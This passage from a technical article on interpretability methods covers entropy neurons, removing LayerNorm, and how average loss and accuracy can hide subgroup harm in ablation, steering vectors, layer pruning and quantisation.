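The six questions that the model now gets wrong each add only 0.04 to the total loss, because the probability of the correct answer fell by just 0.02. The other four were wrong before and are still wrong, but the loss on each falls by 3.89. Total loss therefore falls even though accuracy drops, because loss depends on how far each probability moves, while accuracy depends only on whether it crosses a threshold.

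Which version is better depends on how the output is used. Someone who takes the model's top answer should prefer the original, which is right six times out of ten. Someone who bets according to the probabilities would be ruined by the original, because it gives odds of 99 to 1 against the correct answer on four questions. The changed model is nearly useless to both, but it would do the bettor no great harm.

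Scaling the logits can't produce this result, because the preferred answer changed on six questions. A drop in greedy accuracy on single-token answers always means the intervention changed the order of some logits. When accuracy stays the same but entropy changes, a change of scale is one of the first explanations to check.

### Neurons that change the scale

Some neurons in real models do almost exactly this. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named them "entropy neurons" after finding one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron with large output weights should be useful. But this neuron, which had the 15th-largest weights in the model, also had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron. It added nearly the same amount to every logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output of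 softmax.

Entropy neurons act through the normalisation just before the unembedding matrix. That matrix hardly responds to some directions in the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions among the 768 in GPT-2 small, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively into them. What they write has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the residual vector longer. The normalisation divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, so everything else in the vector shrinks.

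Suppose the part of the vector the matrix reads has length 12 and the part it ignores has length 5. The total length is √(12² + 5²) = 13. If an entropy neuron increases the ignored part to 9, the total becomes 15, and after normalisation the part the matrix reads is 13/15 of its former size. The logits shrink by about the same factor, so b is now about 0.87. In a real model the match is only approximate, because the neuron also writes a little into directions the matrix reads. In GPT-2, the learned shift is also added after the division, so the shift doesn't shrink.

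To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons in GPT-2 small in two ways, over 25,600 tokens of web text. In one they let the normalisation respond to the change as usual, which gives the total effect. In the other they kept the divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. They measured each effect by the absolute change in loss on every token, so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is then

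$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons. In some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The share was around 80% for the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Most of the neurons' effect in those two families comes from something other than rescaling, so the formulas above describe them less well.

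### Lower confidence helps only when the model is wrong

The slope z̄ − z_c predicts how one of these neurons should affect the loss on each token. When the correct token is the model's top choice, its logit is above the expected logit, so softening the distribution raises the loss. When the model is confidently wrong, the correct token's logit is usually below the expected logit, and softening lowers the loss.

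Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small. They capped its activation at the mean, which removes the neuron's effect only where it is unusually active. Without the cap, the loss was slightly higher on tokens that the model predicted correctly and much lower on some of its confident mistakes. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the resulting spike in loss. Removing the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B likewise lowered the loss on correct predictions and raised it on incorrect ones.

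*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports an experiment that set a neuron's activation to a series of fixed values. Higher values raised entropy and left the rank of the true next token mostly unchanged. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

The effect can be large when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a sequence of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model became very confident during the copy because it could predict each token from the original sequence. Capping neuron 11.2378 there reduced entropy by up to 70%. On repeated phrases in ordinary text, the reduction was up to 20%.

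Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, found that entropy neurons also operate when models answer questions from a supplied document. In three models, ablating the 30 strongest entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy on a conversational question-answering test, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. They also ablated the five strongest induction heads, the attention heads that copy from earlier text, on questions that the model had answered correctly while those heads were active. Loss and entropy agreed in this case, both rising because the ablation removed information that the model needed for the answer.

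Entropy can be a poor measure of error. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that induction heads help the model give correct answers but also appear to activate entropy neurons, which make those answers look uncertain. When they scored each response by its highest token entropy, the scores of accurate responses overlapped heavily with those of responses containing invented content.

### Removing the normalisation

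If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor is fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by replacing each token's standard deviation with a constant. They did this one LayerNorm layer at a time (LayerNorm is the normalisation used in GPT-2) and fine-tuned the model between replacements so that it could adapt. They also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact. In GPT-2 Medium, the final loss on web text was only 0.025 higher than the control's.

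They then mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3%, about 30 times the 0.1% change in loss. In the control, both changes were smaller. In the model without LayerNorm, neither metric changed measurably, although the three neurons had the same large weights and the same uniform effect on the logits. This is good evidence that these neurons affect entropy through LayerNorm.

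The ratio of 30 is also about what the scaling formulas predict. If the model started at the best scale, 2/δ = 30 would mean that the ablation raised b by roughly 7%. This is only a rough check, because the neurons' activity and the change in scale both vary from token to token.

A real model is not exactly at the best scale either. On 1,000 sequences of text, Baroni and colleagues report a loss of 2.542 and an entropy of 2.396 for the original GPT-2 XL. The loss exceeds the entropy by 0.146, so the model was slightly overconfident on this text. This gap equals the slope of the loss with respect to b, so average loss has a weak first-order response here, and lowering b by 1% would reduce it by about 0.0015.

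The models without LayerNorm were generally more confident than the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of the difference between the models. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched the LayerNorm-free version's, at about 2.785, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. A researcher who compared only the entropies might have concluded that the missing neurons explained the whole difference.

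GPT-2 XL was an exception, since ablating its top three entropy neurons had the opposite effect on confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also mentions cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, so the direction of the effect needs to be measured in each model.

Researchers often estimate how much an attention head adds to a logit by treating LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. In the same experiments, the error from this shortcut averaged about half the size of the true effect in GPT-2 small. The error was zero in the version without LayerNorm, because the divisor there is fixed.

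### When the top token does change

The claim that entropy neurons don't change the prediction holds for moderate changes to their activations. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested it on prompts that contradict facts the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can continue with "Italy", copied from the prompt, "France", learned in training, or something else. They ablated the entropy neurons in five models and counted how often the answer switched between these categories.

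With mean ablation, the category changed on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. Other replacement values sometimes changed it far more often. Setting the neurons in Llama-3-8B to a value far above their mean changed it on 99.5% of prompts. In GPT-2, setting them to their most common value changed it on 93.8%, against 0.3% for the mean. An extreme value may reorder the logits by causing a large change along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to them, even weakly, but Tighidet and colleagues don't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a neuron that affects only confidence under one ablation can determine the answer under another.

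The changes under mean ablation were small, but in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, ablating the entropy neurons changed the category more often than ablating almost any of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. The effect on the answer is therefore real, though an accuracy test with a few hundred questions would probably miss it.

### Token frequency neurons

Confidence can also change without any change of scale. Stolfo and colleagues found another group of neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 small, which they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency in text. Token frequency is a reasonable fallback when a model cannot predict the next token confidently, and Pythia 410M's predictions tended to be closer to the frequency distribution when entropy was high.

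For five selected neurons, holding the logits fixed along the direction that corresponds to token frequency removed much of the change in loss caused by ablating each neuron. These neurons act on the logits directly, so their effect doesn't depend on the normalisation. They also add different amounts to the logits of different tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied and one is much more common, such a neuron can change which ranks first, which can change greedy accuracy.

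Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves the predictions towards the token frequency distribution but, unexpectedly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving closer to the true frequencies means predicting them less. As with entropy neurons, the resulting drop in confidence raised the loss on tokens that the model had predicted correctly.

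## What average loss hides, and what goes wrong when it is optimised

The change in average loss is the mean of the changes on individual tokens, so an intervention can help half of a text, harm the other half and score zero. With dᵢ for the change in loss on token i,

$$\Delta\bar\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i = \text{harm} - \text{gain}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |d_i| = \text{harm} + \text{gain}$$

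where harm is the sum of all the increases divided by N, and gain is the sum of all the decreases divided by N. If a paper reports both averages, the reader can work out harm and gain separately by adding or subtracting the two and halving the result.

Entropy neurons help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss when they ablated these neurons, which keeps the opposing effects from cancelling. But random changes don't cancel in this average either. An intervention that randomly raised or lowered every token's loss by 0.02 would score 0.02, so the result should be compared with that of a random intervention of similar size.

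Another way to prevent cancellation is to ignore gains. When Li and Janson measured how much of a correct answer's probability a component could restore, they gave no extra credit on prompts where the patched model did better than the full model, so a gain on one prompt couldn't offset a shortfall on another. This is suitable for measuring how well behaviour is restored, but it would hide any real improvement.

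### Rare tokens

In the average loss, gains on some tokens can cancel out harm to others, which is most misleading when the harm falls on a few important tokens. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 tokens, an intervention slightly lowers the loss on 990 ordinary tokens and greatly raises it on the 10 that answer questions.

| Tokens | Number | Change in loss on each | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
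| Ordinary | 990 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |
| Answers | 10 | +0.90 | +0.0090 |
| All | 1,000 | | −0.0009 |

Average loss falls by 0.0009, so the model has improved by this metric. But the loss on each answer rises by 0.9, which cuts the answer's probability to 41% of its former value (e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.41). An answer that had probability 0.60 would drop to 0.24, and if a single alternative held the remaining 0.76, it would become the most likely answer.

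The average absolute change is 0.0189, or 21 times the net change, so it shows that something happened. But it would be the same if every token had changed by 0.0189. Only a separate average over the answer tokens shows where the damage is.

In general, if a share s of the tokens each get worse by x, the others only need to improve by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,x$$

to cancel the damage. With 1% of tokens and x = 0.9, that is 0.009 nats each. With 0.1% of tokens, it is 0.0009. A larger sample of the same text doesn't help, because the share of answer tokens stays the same.

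Average KL divergence avoids the cancellation but still dilutes large changes on a few tokens. A divergence on 1% of tokens adds only a hundredth of its size to the average.

### Simple word statistics

A language model can also achieve much of its low loss without doing anything sophisticated. After "United", the word "States" is likely in almost any document. An n-gram model predicts each token from the few tokens before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur in text. *Dmitry's Koan*, a post about precision in interpretability research, argues that n-grams of up to three or four tokens account for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model, but that they obviously don't explain Llama.

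This is because equal reductions in loss are not equal improvements in quality. In an invented example, an untrained model has a loss of 10.8 nats, an n-gram model 4.8 and a good language model 2.8. The n-gram model achieves 6.0 of the 8.0 nats of improvement, or 75%, but its perplexity is still 122, compared with 16 for the good model. Nearly everything people use language models for depends on the remaining 25%. According to the post, even a transformer much smaller than GPT-1 would beat the n-gram model.

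This affects any score that expresses loss as a percentage of a large gap, including loss recovered. The post recommends comparing with weaker versions of the same model, such as earlier training checkpoints. A researcher who wants to explain a model down to a loss of 3.2 would find the checkpoint with that loss and run the experiment on it too. That gives the loss a concrete meaning, but it requires checkpoints that many developers don't release.

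The post gives no measurement for its claim about n-grams. Chang and Bergen (2025) provide related evidence in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They looked for the parts of a transformer that make bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. They froze the model's weights and trained a mask that set some of them to zero, so that the masked model would match bigram probabilities while keeping few weights.

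All eight GPT-2 and Pythia models tested contained bigram subnetworks. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights had token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model. Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model severely worsened its loss and made it generate one common token over and over. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

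The 0.17% leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits, which Chang and Bergen didn't mask. The bigram subnetworks may rely heavily on these matrices. Chang and Bergen also found good bigram subnetworks in randomly initialised models, particularly after inserting trained versions of these matrices.

The experiments also don't measure how much of the average loss bigrams account for. The full Pythia 1B's losses correlate with bigram losses at 0.632, so bigrams account for about 40% of the variation in loss from token to token (0.632 squared), but two models can have perfectly correlated losses and very different averages. The experiments do establish that a small set of weights for simple predictions has a very large effect on average loss. An ablation that raises the loss a lot may have damaged those weights, whatever ability the researcher meant to study.

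Low test loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned something general. *Dmitry's Koan* gives the example of a quotation from obscure fan fiction that fans have copied onto a few dozen web pages. Some copies end up in the training data and others in the test data, so a circuit that memorises the quotation lowers the test loss.

### Subgroups with no effect or the opposite effect

Splitting tokens into ordinary ones and answers assumes that the researcher knows which tokens matter, but sometimes the relevant groups are less obvious. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes how an average can mislead in this case. If an intervention raises a metric on one set of prompts and has no effect on a second set, the average over both sets still rises, and a researcher who sees only that average would conclude that the intervention works in general.

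The post's first example comes from the indirect-object task. A feature (a direction in the activations, found by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder) seemed important for the task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only in prompts where the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary ... John gave a drink to". The second example is a steering vector for supporting gun rights. The average response rose smoothly with the strength of steering, but the vector shifted the response in the wrong direction on a significant fraction of prompts.

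Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of two-option questions, with each set about one behaviour. They steered Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the option that showed the behaviour and the one that didn't. For each question, they fitted a line through the seven results and took its slope as the effect of steering. On several sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

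Part of the variation came from whether the desired option was labelled A or B. Steering worked better with B on a set of questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, and better with A on a set about whether the model knows it is a language model. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random in the data used to make the vectors, so balancing that data did not remove this dependence. Averaging over a balanced test set helps to hide it, because the average mixes A and B cases in equal numbers.

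Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Every type of prompt produced a positive average effect, but steering moved the logit difference in the wrong direction on about a third of all samples. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The average can hide these failures because larger gains offset them. If steering adds 1.0 to the logit difference on two-thirds of samples and subtracts 0.5 on the rest, the average effect is still +0.5.

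Braun and colleagues count any movement in the wrong direction as a reversal, however small, so the model's answer on a reversed sample may not have changed. Both studies use multiple-choice questions and old models, so the figure of one third may not apply to current models or free text. Both also use logit difference, which shows that the problem comes from averaging and would affect any metric.

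Activation differences can partly predict, before steering, how reliable a steering vector will be. Braun and colleagues found that when the differences averaged into the vector pointed in similar directions, the vector had a larger effect and moved fewer samples in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also finds that this agreement predicts reliability, as does a clear separation between activations with and without the behaviour.

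### A task that got worse while loss improved

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, observed that one of Pythia 160M's abilities got worse during ordinary training, without any intervention, while the model's average loss improved. They tested its checkpoints on a fixed sample of text from the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on.

| Training step | Average loss |
|---|---|
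| 1,000 | 3.734 |
| 2,000 | 3.140 |
| 3,000 | 2.964 |
| 5,000 | 2.801 |
| 10,000 | 2.677 |

They also gave the model prompts for the indirect-object task and checked which of the two names had the higher logit. Accuracy started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. At step 2,000, the model assigned average probabilities of 0.0238 to the repeated name and 0.0118 to the correct one. The model was learning to prefer the wrong name between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when loss fell fastest.

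The dip also occurred in nine other training runs of the same model with different random seeds, data order or initial weights. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%. The dip also appeared with new names and new sentence templates, so it wasn't specific to one test.

The cause seems to be that two abilities develop at different times. Some attention heads were already copying the repeated name into the prediction, while the head that later suppresses that name was almost inactive. When Dahiya and Blondin took this head's weights from the end of training and put them into the model at step 2,000, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Why copying develops first is unknown.

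Accuracy would also have missed the reversal if it had been scored by whether the model wrote the right name. At step 2,000, the most probable token was neither of the two names on 98.67% of prompts, so the score would have been close to zero and looked like simple inability. The average logit difference was −0.753, which clearly showed a preference for the wrong name.

Accuracy on a test of factual recall with a distracting second fact fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7%. Dahiya and Blondin found no such dip in subject-verb agreement. We therefore can't tell from a falling average loss which abilities are improving.

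This case shows that the dilution in the invented sample of 1,000 tokens can happen in practice. But training changes every weight over thousands of steps, so we can't infer from it how often an ablation or a steering vector would have the same effect.

### Optimal ablation

So far the average has only been a way of measuring an intervention. Some methods go further and use it to choose the intervention. Optimal ablation, from Li and Janson, is a careful example. To ablate a component, they:

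1. Choose a set of prompts and record the full model's predictions.
2. Replace the component's output with a constant vector a, which is the same for every prompt. They usually start from the component's average output.
3. Measure the average loss against the recorded predictions.
4. Adjust a by gradient descent to reduce this loss, keeping all the model's weights fixed, and repeat until it stops improving.

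The result is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where M(X) is the full model's prediction on prompt X and M_A(X, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a. The loss that remains, over and above the full model's own, is the component's importance.

Li and Janson argue for this on the grounds that a component's importance should be measured by how well the model could do without the information it carries. A constant carries no information about the prompt. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can achieve a lower loss than the best constant. Resample ablation uses a random value chosen independently of the prompt, so its expected loss is an average over many constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

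They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If ablation only deletes the information, the sensible prediction is 50% for each label, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If ablation inserts the component's output from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The infinite loss reflects the inserted value more than the component.

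Optimal ablation produces the lowest loss by construction, so its low loss is not evidence that it measures importance well. Comparing it with counterfactual ablation gives better evidence. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a similar prompt with different names, but is hard to set up for most tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation's ranking of components matched counterfactual ablation's most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

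Optimal ablation also makes the circuit that researchers built by hand for this task look closer to the best available. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Under the other ablations, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson argue that a circuit based on such thorough study ought to be close to the best, so the other ablations must overstate its loss. This is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is nearly right, and later work has questioned how faithful that circuit is.

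In a third test, they removed the subject from factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five attention layers at a time. The best group of layers restored 42.6% of the lost probability after optimal ablation of the subject, compared with 20.2% for the best group with random noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored an average of 1.7% with optimal ablation and 7.0% with random noise. Optimal ablation therefore separates the groups more clearly, but nobody knows the true answer to check this against.

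The constant still minimises only the average loss across prompts. Suppose one of the classifier's two inputs makes up 90% of the prompts. The best constant then leads the model to predict 90% for that input's label and 10% for the other, whichever input it receives. With these invented proportions, the loss is 0.105 on the common input and 2.303 on the rare one, an average of 0.325. On a balanced set, the average would be 0.693. The component is equally necessary for telling the two inputs apart in both cases, but average loss makes it appear less than half as important on the unbalanced set.

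Li and Janson also mention the risk that a well-chosen constant activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. The ablated model would then do well for reasons that have little to do with the original model. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. There is little direct evidence for the risk or for their argument against it.

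### Beating the original model

If Li and Janson had optimised the loss against the true next token rather than against the full model's predictions, an ablated model could have scored better than the original.

A model trained on all kinds of text may make compromises that worsen its performance on individual tasks. For example, attention heads that make repeated names less likely may be useful in ordinary text but harmful in the indirect-object task. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to both the correct name and the wrong one, and removing such a head changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The loss on the correct name falls from 0.693 to 0.357, while the KL divergence from the original model rises from 0 to 0.087.

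This change can't improve on the original model's KL divergence, which is already zero, the minimum. Loss on the true tokens can still improve, and Li and Janson note that larger models' loss is more than 1 nat lower than GPT-2's.

A search for a circuit that minimises loss on the true tokens tends to leave out components that hurt performance on the task. The resulting circuit may perform the task well but be a poor account of how the full model performs it.

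### Steering vectors trained on text

The steering vectors in the first section came from subtracting one average activation from another, with no training. Researchers can also learn the vector by gradient descent. The simplest objective is ordinary language-modelling loss, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes alongside the difference of means. The training data consist of instructions x and responses yᶜ that express the concept. The model's weights stay fixed, and training finds the vector v that minimises

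$$-\sum_{i}\ln p_v\big(y^c_i \mid x,\, y^c_1,\dots,y^c_{i-1}\big)$$

Minimising average loss rewards the vector for making every token of the response more likely, whether or not the token relates to the concept. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and only five mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A vector that imitates the response's general style might lower the loss on the other 95 tokens by 0.1 each, for a total of 9.5. A vector that makes the five bridge tokens more than four times as likely lowers their loss by 1.5 each, for a total of 7.5. Training would therefore favour the first vector. It can also combine the two effects, but the objective gives no extra weight to the bridge tokens.

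Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, propose an alternative called RePS, short for reference-free preference steering. It uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without (y). The part of the objective that promotes the concept compares their average log-probabilities per token:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\ln p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\ln p_v(y \mid x)$$

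Training increases Δ⁺. A second part of the objective removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the response without the concept. When β⁺ is 1, any change that makes both responses equally more likely per token cancels out, so improving general fluency doesn't raise Δ⁺.

But β⁺ is often larger than 1. The paper sets it to the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. If the neutral response has a log-probability of −60 and the steered response −100, β⁺ is 40. The steered response then dominates the first part, which comes close to weighted language-modelling loss. The second part still compares the two responses evenly, because its weight is 1 whenever the unsteered model prefers the neutral response.

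Wu and colleagues found that training with RePS produced better steering than training with language-modelling loss on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. RePS was as good as that loss at suppressing concepts in Gemma 2 and better in the larger Gemma 3 models. This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it isn't evidence for the worry about style, because a vector can steer poorly for other reasons.

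There is more direct evidence that optimising loss favours simple statistics. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to keep the weights that best reproduced the full model's predictions. As they forced the masks to keep fewer weights, the remaining subnetworks behaved less like the full model and more like bigram models. In Pythia 1B, one such subnetwork kept 0.93% of the weights and contained 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork, an overlap 15.3 times greater than chance. When few enough weights can be kept, the most efficient way to reduce average loss is to preserve the simple predictions and lose the rest. Fine-tuning after pruning usually minimises average loss too, so it has a related weakness, but these experiments don't test it.

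### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{loss on the target text} + \lambda\,\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here the bar means an average over tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty stops the optimiser from making large changes elsewhere for a small gain on the target text. It also penalises corrections to the original model's mistakes, and it covers only the kinds of text on which the researcher computes it. Because it is an average, losing a rare ability still changes it little. The masks that drifted towards bigram predictions were trained to match the full model's output, so matching the original on average doesn't prevent that drift.

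A penalty can also block the change the researcher wants. Wu and colleagues argue this about BiPO, an earlier preference method that scores each response relative to its probability under the original model. A response to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely under the original model, so staying close to that model works against steering. They hypothesise that BiPO fails at drastic steering for this reason, and they cite other work that found it less effective on large models. A KL penalty could avoid the conflict if the researcher applied it only to text where the behaviour should stay the same, but for a vector that is active on every prompt, the researcher would have to decide which text that is.

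Reporting results by group deals with dilution more directly. For the sample of 1,000 tokens, the report would give a separate average for the answer tokens. For a steering vector, it would give the share of reversed samples and split the results by answer letter. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends always reporting the variance alongside the average, which at least shows that the effect isn't uniform.

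The groups are hard to know in advance. Tan and colleagues could explain much of the variation on some datasets by the position or wording of the answer, but on others most remained unexplained. Trying many groupings after the fact creates false discoveries. With 20 independent groups and no real effect in any, testing each at the 5% level will flag at least one 64% of the time. Estimates from small groups are also noisy. If a third of samples are truly reversed, the standard error of the measured share is 2 percentage points with 500 samples but 15 points with 10.

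Held-out tasks, meaning tests not used in the optimisation, can catch damage that no average over text would show. Averaging over new text of the same kind dilutes rare tokens in the same way, so it can't replace these tasks. The tasks also need a sensitive enough score, as the Pythia case illustrates, and they can only detect the loss of abilities that someone thought to test.

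## Removing or replacing parts of a model: cases where the metrics disagree

The choice of test can affect whether removing layers from a language model looks harmless. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted growing numbers of layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on a knowledge test stayed flat and then collapsed. Loss, measured after some repair work on the models, rose smoothly through the point where that accuracy collapsed. Accuracy on two other tests fell from the start.

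### Deleting whole layers

Gromov and colleagues pruned a model in four steps:

1. Choose a number n of layers to remove.
2. For every block of n consecutive layers, measure the angle between the residual-stream vector that enters the block and the one that leaves it, at the last token of a text. Average this over many texts.
3. Delete the block with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side of it.
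4. Optionally, fine-tune the shortened model for a short time on web text. They call this "healing".

With x⁽ˡ⁾ for the vector entering layer ℓ, the angle is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

A small angle means the block hardly turns the vector, so the layers after the cut should receive roughly the same input as before. In most of the models, the smallest angles were in the deeper half, though never in a block that included the last layer.

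As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, stayed nearly flat and then dropped to chance. The drop came when about 45–55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing raised accuracy a little and slightly delayed the drop.

Gromov and colleagues also measured loss on held-out pages from C4, the collection of web text that they used for healing. Without healing, loss rose sharply to the level of random guessing at about the points where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and linearly through those points. In Llama-2-70B, it kept rising slowly until at least 80% of the layers had been removed, well past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

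In three more tests on Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending for a passage). But on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed flat at first as pruning increased.

| Measurement on Llama-2-70B | What it would suggest by itself |
|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | About 40% of the layers can go at almost no cost, and then the model fails abruptly |
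| Loss without healing | The model fails at about the point where MMLU accuracy does |
| Loss after healing | Each extra layer removed costs a little, and there is no breaking point |
| GSM8K or HellaSwag accuracy | Even light pruning does harm |

Loss and MMLU accuracy disagree only after healing, so the fine-tuning probably causes much of the disagreement. It minimised average loss on C4 text, which is also what the loss metric measures. Chang and Bergen's experiments suggest that a damaged model would recover simple word statistics first under that objective, because their masks preserved those statistics when few weights could be kept. We can infer that a healed model may regain good grammar and common phrases but still be unable to pick the right letter on MMLU. Gromov and colleagues think that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge, but they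 list it as an open question why healing removes the jump in loss and not the one in accuracy.

The scoring rule may also contribute. If pruning steadily shrinks the logit differences that favor the right answers, many of them can cross zero at nearly the same time. Accuracy would stay flat until then, even though the model was already being damaged.

To explain the GSM8K and HellaSwag results, Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. They also considered whether small errors build up when the model has to write many tokens, but the results on MMLU with written reasoning count against this. The reasoning explanation fits HellaSwag less well than GSM8K, because HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense with no steps to work through. HellaSwag might track loss simply because of how it is scored. An MMLU answer is one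 letter, whereas HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities of whole sentence endings, which is closer to measuring loss. These experiments don't separate the two explanations.

### The same accuracy with different answers

There is direct evidence that a flat accuracy curve can hide changes. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, dropped the last layers of Llama-2 13B, as Gromov and colleagues had done, and compared the answers question by question. MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but the number of "flips" rose almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped. A flip is an answer that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so

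$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{gained} - \text{lost}, \qquad \text{flips} = \text{gained} + \text{lost}$$

where "gained" is the share of questions that became right and "lost" the share that became wrong. This is the same arithmetic as for harm and gain in average loss. If accuracy falls by 1 percentage point and flips are 11%, the model lost 6% of the questions and gained 5%.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Dutta and colleagues compared six schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused a negligible number of flips. These counts exclude changes from one wrong option to another, which would raise the MMLU figure by 43%.

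The near balance between gains and losses is surprising, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of landing on the right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. In the chat version of Llama-2-70B, this gap averaged 0.758 on MMLU questions that the model got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

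If the model started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 (an invented total), it would lose 30 of them and change 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, it would gain 18, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues find that the share that becomes right is typically more than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. If it were half, the model would gain 26 and accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, even though more than 5% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong.

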